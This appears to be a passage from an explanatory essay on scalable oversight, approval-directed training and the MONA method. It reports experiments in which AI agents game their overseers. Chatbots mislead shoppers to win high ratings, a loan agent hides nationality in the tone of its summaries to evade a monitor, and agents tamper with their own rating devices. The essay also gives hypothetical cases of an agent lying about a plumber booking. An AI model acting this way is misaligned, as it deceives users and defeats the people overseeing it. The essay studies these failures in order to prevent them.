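In the first version, the system chose training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of which are gibberish. If one in 100,000 makes sense, a million training questions would include only about ten sensible ones. The program could be wrong about every sensible question and still be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Hugh might also behave oddly if a random process produced a sensible question about the methodology of science, because he would suspect a trick.

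The repair is to have the program predict questions as well as answers. In the log, a 0 comes before a question with Hugh's answer, and a 1 comes before a question alone. The 1 per cent procedure becomes:

1. J answers the question that someone has asked.
2. The program predicts what would follow a 1, and this prediction becomes the training question Q.
3. Hugh works out his answer to Q, consulting J along the way.
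4. The system picks a random question Q* from those J answered in steps 1 and 3. It then tosses a coin, and logs either 0, Q and Hugh's answer, or 1 and Q*.

For example, when Hugh works on a contract, he asks J about its pages, and any of those questions may become Q*. The program learns that people ask about pages of contracts, so it starts producing such questions for training. If its predictions are good, the training questions have the same distribution as the questions J really has to answer.

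Like random reviews of an agent's actions, this sampling can miss rare disasters. Christiano assumed a very powerful predictor and expected that a realistic one would require many new ideas.

### Amplification on toy problems

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version of this called Iterated Amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. An expert answers a question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to the current agent. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines the answers. That model answers many more questions with the agent's help, and the agent trains on those answers. All these processes run at the same time.

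In one of five tasks, the agent saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's place after ten shuffles, the expert asked the agent where the item would be after five, then where an item in that place would be after another five. At first the agent answered at random, but the expert could look up the result of one shuffle, so the agent learned to answer for two or three shuffles, then four to seven, and so on.

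The agent learned all five tasks. The expert had to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed far fewer examples from the expert because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it. It took somewhat more training steps than ordinary training and about twice as much computation per question.

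The expert was a hand-written program, however, and the researchers say their results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and expected later versions to use feedback from people.

Letting the overseer consult copies of the agent looked promising for two reasons. First, an overseer comparing two designs for a transit system could ask the copies about costs, likely use and risks, then decide how much each matters, and the agent would learn these value judgments along with the facts. Second, the method doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the agent can still learn from them.

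### People who each see part of an argument

Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each rated one step. The claim counted as true only if every step passed. The table shows results for 49 such arguments, based on 2,722 judgments.

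| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Ought also chose the pass marks separately for each row after seeing the results. Three other settings gave between 55 and 67 per cent for the most detailed arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that the third row is better than the second.

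The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. Under a single fixed pass mark, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence was missing.

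Hugh could have the same trouble with his contract. He noticed the conflict between pages 12 and 47 because both summaries mentioned the type of pipe. If one had left it out, every summary might still have been accurate, but he would have had no reason to ask about the pipe.

### Checking the checkers

Another way to share the work is to have people judge other people's judgments. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others read two answers, criticized them and then answered the question themselves. Further participants did the same with two critiques. In the last two rows of the table, the AI model Qwen2.5-72B wrote everything that people judged.

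| Questions | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Judging two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Harder mathematics, judging AI | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English, judging AI | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Much of the improvement came from using more people's work. The last result in the first row took about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 85.9 per cent of the time. The remaining eight points of improvement are better evidence that criticism itself helps.

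On the harder questions, the AI's first answers were right 63.3 and 65.6 per cent of the time. People who judged those answers did slightly better than the AI and far better than they had done alone. Further levels of criticism had no consistent effect.

AI models were much worse at this when they judged AI answers. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.1 per cent. At the third level of criticism, the figures were 2.7 and 1.3 per cent. These models are small and old by current standards, but the result is a bad sign for bootstrapping, because copies of the same agent often make the same mistake.

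### Repeated rounds with language models

Models can improve over several rounds of training if a reliable process selects what they learn from. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained a four-billion-parameter model on curated examples of its own earlier work. By the fifth generation, its planning performance had more than doubled in every area they tested.

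*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested self-training with a checker that was always right but without a stronger model as a teacher. Each round helped, but the gains did not accelerate. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original model overtook the trained ones. Training had therefore helped the model find solutions in fewer attempts without expanding what it could eventually find. In bootstrapping, Hugh would have neither a stronger teacher nor a perfect checker.

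*Recursive Language Models* (2025), in which a large model solves long tasks by calling copies of itself, comes closer to Hugh's use of copies. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, improved substantially after training on selected records of the large model's work. This was a single round of training with a much larger teacher, so it does not show that a model can bootstrap itself.

### How errors grow from round to round

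Arthur trains on ratings that Hugh gave with an earlier Arthur's help, so mistakes from one round can enter the next. Let e be the chance that an answer from Arthur is wrong after one round. In the next round, Hugh asks for k answers, and each wrong one has a chance c of spoiling his rating. Distillation adds a new error with probability ε. If all these errors are independent, the chance of a wrong answer after the next round is

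e′ = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ce)ᵏ.

When errors are rare, this is roughly ε + kce. If kc is below 1, the error rate settles near ε / (1 − kc). If kc is above 1, errors multiply.

For Hugh's contract, k is 60. Most misread pages would not change his rating, and he could catch some mistakes by asking two copies about the same page. The table assumes that ε is 1 per cent and that Arthur starts with the same error rate.

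| Chance that a misread page spoils the rating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 12% | 31% | 61% |

Hugh could not tell from the first round which row he was in, and he would get only a weak hint from the second. Asking two copies helps only if they make different mistakes.

In the shuffling task, k is 2 and nearly any wrong answer spoils the result. With ε at 1 per cent, the agent would correctly answer questions about 32 to 63 shuffles, the fifth level of difficulty, 73 per cent of the time (0.99³¹). With ε at 0.1 per cent, it would be right 97 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed such losses. At each level, the expert with the agent's help was slightly less accurate than the agent had been one level below, and the agent at that level was less accurate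 than the expert.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain of overseers would work if each model oversaw a stronger one, which then became the next overseer. Every link has to hold, so

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance that one link holds. They measured single links by having models play four games against each other, then calculated the best chain for each game without running any chains. They considered a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the weaker player wins about one game in eleven. The chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other three. A judge who guesses wins half of the debates, so even the best figure is barely above chance.

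### Copying the overseer or pleasing the overseer

In distillation, Arthur can learn to write either what Hugh would write with help or what Hugh, with help, would approve of. Considered judgment uses the first method, imitation, and so did the 2018 experiments. The experiments' success is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent trained on approval would work.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what imitation and training on approval would each produce in the limit. Perfect imitation leads to a huge tree of people who consult one another. Its answers depend on what those people do, and it may miss ideas that nobody can reach by splitting a question into parts. With training on approval, the tree also contains models optimized for the approval of the people who consult them. These models may produce better ideas than any person would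 have had, since recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one. They may also learn to mislead people at every level of the tree.

This worsens the growth of errors. If Arthur imitates Hugh, a misread page is an accident, and Hugh's checks have a fair chance of catching it. Training on approval instead favours the mistakes that Hugh's checks miss, which raises c. For example, a summary of page 12 that says "standard terms, nothing to pay" might get a higher rating than the accurate one.

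In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how an AI judge's ability affects this. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to win a judge's approval for its answers to school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Size of the judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
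|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judge as large as the agent ended up approving nearly everything while the answers got worse. The largest judge was harder to fool, but training on its approval did not make the agent more accurate either. Training on correct answers, rather than on a judge's approval, raised accuracy by about 5 points. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every line was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

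These judges worked alone, and one that could ask a copy to redo the addition might have noticed the mistake. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead has a second model criticize each solution, as the challenger did in Christiano's 2015 protocol, and lets the first model reply before the judge decides. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank debate against other ways of extending human supervision to deployed agents.

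Hubinger mentions a way to train on approval and still end up with a tree of people. The overseer could rate each answer by how close it is to what they would have written before seeing it. But this would lose the advantage of training on approval, because an idea better than the overseer's own would get a low rating.

Byrnes doubts that any of these training loops would work very well or produce very powerful AI, but thinks approval-direction may still be viable without them. He compares it to a person who takes pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. If they think of deceiving this role model, the plan immediately feels wrong because they imagine the role model disapproving. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build an AI that works this way. A commenter on his post objected that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually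 good.

Hubinger also warns that the overseer can approve an idea because it sounds convincing, even if it proves useless in practice. The overseer can learn from the failure if it appears quickly, but if it takes years, an agent trained on approval may seem much more capable than it is.

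## Showing the overseer the consequences

An overseer is less likely to approve an idea that merely sounds convincing if they see its consequences first. The 2014 essay on Arbital lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that the hypothetical Hugh may use for his ratings. MONA forbids the use of hindsight because it guards against a different kind of exploitation.

Suppose Hugh waits until Friday to rate Arthur's messages about the tap. By then he knows that no plumber came on Thursday, so he rates "All sorted for Thursday" 0.1 instead of the 0.95 he would have given it on sight. Hindsight has removed an error that Arthur could exploit in a single step, so the lie no longer gets him a high rating.

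Now suppose Arthur also chooses whether an independent inspector or the plumber will report on the repair. Seventy per cent of repairs are sound in either case. The inspector reports faults honestly, while the plumber always reports success. If Hugh rates the choice in advance, he gives the inspector 0.8 and the plumber 0.3. If he instead waits for the report, he gives 1 for a good one and 0 for a bad one. Choosing the inspector then scores 0.7 on average, and choosing the plumber scores 1. Under these later ratings, Arthur learns to let plumbers report on their own work, so Hugh doesn't hear about the faulty repairs.

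The general problem, as Ngo has described it, is that if a series of actions gives the overseer too favorable a view of the final result, and the overseer looks at the whole series before rating anything, every action in it gets a high rating. The overseer then does manually what ordinary reinforcement learning does by adding up later rewards. But Ngo also pointed out that an overseer who rates actions in advance has less information. When an agent sends an email, for example, the overseer may have no idea whether it is a good one, though the reply would make that much clearer.

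### Shoppers who learn what they bought

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested hindsight on chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how useful the purchase will be, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. If U is how well things turn out for the shopper, the rating reflects

E[U], given what the shopper believes after the conversation.

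Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) replaces the shopper's guess with a simulation. The shopper decides what to buy, a second model simulates the result, and only then does the shopper rate the chatbot. The rating now reflects

E[U], given what the simulator predicts.

The simulator does not read the conversation, so a false claim about a television cannot change its prediction. The chatbot still gains by influencing what the shopper buys, but only if the purchase turns out well in the simulation.

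In each task, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, restaurants or online courses. The shopper needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and had to ask about it. Liang and colleagues scored the true usefulness of each conversation as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacked the feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

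A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and simulated the results. The researchers trained smaller models as chatbots on 10,000 of its comparisons per task. The shopper learned whether the purchase had the feature under "partial hindsight" and got the full information under "oracle hindsight".

When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true usefulness fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71 per cent of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With partial hindsight, true usefulness was 0.18, and it was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model ran the simulation.

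Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained from Llama 3 8B. The participants rated the chatbot twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. After the second rating, these buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
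| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same. If the second rating is close to what people would say on reflection, the average approval error was about 1.1 points for the first chatbot and almost zero for the second.

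Partial hindsight could still leave a false claim undetected. In one test, a simulated shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, so the shopper bought it. Partial hindsight would have revealed only that the purchase had adjustable racks, so the shopper never learned that the other model met the requirement for $180 less. Oracle hindsight would have exposed this, but outside a simulation nobody can see how every rejected option would have turned out.

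The overseer also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N periods ahead shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 per week, 31 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth week, but only 0.5 per cent beyond the fiftieth. The proof assumes that the overseer sees the outcomes accurately, but Hugh doesn't if the plumber writes the report.

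These are good results against single-step exploitation, even though the models are small and the tasks simple. They provide little evidence about multi-step exploitation. The chatbot did nothing after the purchase, and a table of facts determined whether a television had 8K resolution, so the chatbot had no way to make a bad purchase look good later.

### Hiding nationality in the tone

Farquhar and colleagues designed their loan experiment around an outcome that an agent should not pursue by every available means. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and summarized the relevant facts without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then saw only this summary and accepted or rejected the application. It got 1 point if its decision matched the one on record and lost 1 point otherwise.

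The researchers had rigged the records. Every Welsh applicant had been successful and every English applicant unsuccessful, while the difference between income and expenses predicted only 70 per cent of the decisions. An agent that judged applicants by their finances could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

and a higher score meant that it was using nationality. A monitoring model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for any mention of nationality, even an indirect one.

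Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the agent's score above 0.4, yet the monitor rarely penalized it, and the average penalty was below 0.002. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. The agent also made some applicants look worse by stressing information missing from their applications, such as a credit history.

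Across the dataset, swapping the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The swap made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for the summary was the monitor's rating, which was the same for slanted and neutral summaries, so the agent had no reason to slant it.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it by tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, an agent can learn to hide its reasoning even when the monitor doesn't penalize it for showing that reasoning.

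### Why the hiding came back

Farquhar and colleagues then gave MONA a form of hindsight. For each summary, a copy of the model that was frozen during training made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, but it still quickly learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

The frozen copy didn't need to know any code. Like most readers, it was more likely to accept an application when the summary described it warmly. Suppose it makes the recorded decision 70 per cent of the time after neutral summaries and 85 per cent of the time after slanted ones. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns −1, the average reward is 0.4 for neutral summaries and 0.7 for slanted ones. Once that reward counts as approval, training favours slanted summaries.

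Discrimination can arise in this procedure without anyone approving of it. The agent writes a summary that looks harmless, the frozen copy responds to its tone, and the agent earns the reward because the decision matched the records. A human overseer who rated summaries by how the decisions turned out could make the same mistake without noticing that the summary was slanted.

Under ordinary training, the agent seems to have started with this simple trick and then improved on it. Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the ordinary agent's summaries and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage over the frozen model, so the slant must have worked on a reader with no special training. The advantage then grew as the agent learned to read its own hints better than an outsider could, which does require coordination between the two steps.

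### Separating an action from its rating

The frozen copy resembles an earlier attempt to stop agents from influencing their own ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with a rating before it reaches the training program. Late ratings are especially vulnerable because the action has had time to affect the person who gives the rating or the device that records it.

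Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training reinforces only the action that the overseer rated. If tampering adds the same amount c to any rating, the program receives

observed rating = overseer's rating of the proposed action + c,

where c depends on the action the agent carried out and not on the one it proposed.

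Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 0.8, and pressing a button that adds 5 points to the next rating deserves 0.2. If the overseer rates the action that the agent carries out, pressing the button earns 5.2. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button a tenth of the time raises every rating by 0.5 on average, whichever action it proposes for rating. Honest work then averages 1.3 and pressing the button 0.7, so the agent learns to work honestly.

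Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded each rating, so an agent could change the rating by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic training on approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
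| Myopic training on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the third row tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. The approval in these tests came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they provide little evidence about overseers who make mistakes.

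Decoupled approval works only if tampering changes all ratings equally, but a message that misleads Hugh about itself raises only its own rating, whether Arthur sends it or merely proposes it. Decoupling also rules out ordinary hindsight, because the agent usually doesn't carry out the action that the overseer rates. That action then has no real consequences, so the overseer has to forecast or simulate them.

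### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to arrive at a rating, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the rating | What can still get through |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | Single actions that fool the overseer |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next | Single actions that fool the overseer, including the start of a plan that the overseer could not carry out |
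| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Multi-step hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report as unwanted |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and rates the consequences | Nearly every multi-step hack, except those that depend on something the simulator leaves out |
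| Has the agent finish the task in reality, and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | Everything that ordinary training lets through |

The first method is safe but restrictive, because the overseer approves only of steps they could follow up themselves. Judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of it and carrying it out, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

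RLHS comes closest to the fourth method, because the shopper finishes the task by buying something and a simulator supplies the result. In the loan experiment, the frozen copy finished the task. In both cases the agent could influence whoever finished it. The loan agent used this influence to get around a rule, and the dishwasher chatbot used it to steer a shopper to a needlessly expensive model. Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses sycophancy, but for future superhuman systems they consider it safer to rely on foresight and to deal with single-step exploitation in other ways, such as giving the overseer more help.

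### Forecasts that are too good

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues mention such markets as one way to obtain high-effort approval, but warn about them, using the loan experiment as an example. Traders who notice the slant in a summary will predict a high reward, because they are paid for predicting the reward and not for mentioning that the agent is discriminating. The overseer sees the high price, approves the summary and rewards the hack.

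A few months after publishing the method, its developers excluded prediction markets. They explained that the overseer must not rate outcomes predicted by a highly accurate simulator of the future, because this would restore the incentive for multi-step hacks. If a market correctly predicts an average reward of 0.7 for slanted summaries and 0.4 for neutral ones, the agent has the same reason to slant them as if the overseer had waited for the decisions.

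This makes it harder to say what a good overseer is. Better forecasts usually bring approval closer to V*, but a forecast of the wrong quantity becomes more dangerous as it gets more accurate. Under MONA, the overseer has to understand why an action should help and approve of the way it helps. A research team could do both if its members report what they find objectionable, which a price can't show.

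Christiano has pointed out that overseers can have a similar problem even when they rate an action before seeing its results. People often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before. Suppose an agent protects a company's network, and the overseer has noticed that there tend to be no alarms in weeks when the agent changes the logging settings. The overseer therefore approves of the next change in advance. But the earlier changes may have silenced the alarms without stopping the attacks. Because the overseer judges the new change by the apparent results of the old ones, an agent gets a higher rating if its earlier changes produced misleading results.

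An overseer could disregard an action's past success and approve it only if they can explain why it works. Christiano thinks this rule would exclude too many useful actions, because capable agents will often find actions that work for reasons nobody can easily discover. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. An overseer following this rule would have rejected it, and developers who dropped the rule would have built a more useful agent.

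### When to wait for the outcome

Hindsight can reward luck as well as good judgment. Suppose nine out of ten plumbers who have not confirmed a booking turn up anyway. If Hugh waits until Friday, and gives "All sorted for Thursday" 0.95 when the plumber came and 0.1 when he did not, the message averages

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865.

The honest message gets 0.8 either way, so Arthur learns to send the false one. To give the false message the 0.3 it deserves, Hugh needs to see the unanswered booking form and judge what Arthur knew at the time. *Abstract approval-direction* requires the overseer to know what the agent knows, so by that standard Hugh needs the form but does not need to wait until Friday.

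Waiting helps most when the overseer cannot access what the agent knows, but the outcome will reveal it. Judging in hindsight is also safe only if a result that looks good is good, and the agent cannot influence what the overseer sees in the meantime. A shopper who needs an 8K television is nearly in this position, because anyone can check the resolution and the chatbot has no further role. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the reward measured agreement with discriminatory records, so a decision could score well because it was unfair. In the repair example, Hugh cared about the right outcome, but Arthur had influenced how Hugh would learn about it by choosing who would report on the repair.

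Long tasks make both choices worse. Over hundreds of steps, an agent has many chances to affect what the overseer will eventually see, which makes hindsight riskier. The overseer's forecasts for the early steps also become less reliable, and an agent trained on them can exploit their errors one step at a time. Liang and colleagues expect that complicated, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the user and the context. Under Farquhar and colleagues' ranking, simulating more of the agent's own later steps would also bring the method closer to ordinary training.

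Developers could instead keep real outcomes out of training and use them only to check the overseer's forecasts. If Hugh rated a certain kind of action 0.8 in advance, and an independent inspection later finds that such actions were worth 0.3, he learns that he rated them too high, without having rewarded any action for its result. He will then want to correct the ratings and retrain the agent. The new ratings may be better forecasts if he first works out why he was wrong. But if he only adjusts them until they match the results, he has begun to train the agent on outcomes, though more slowly.
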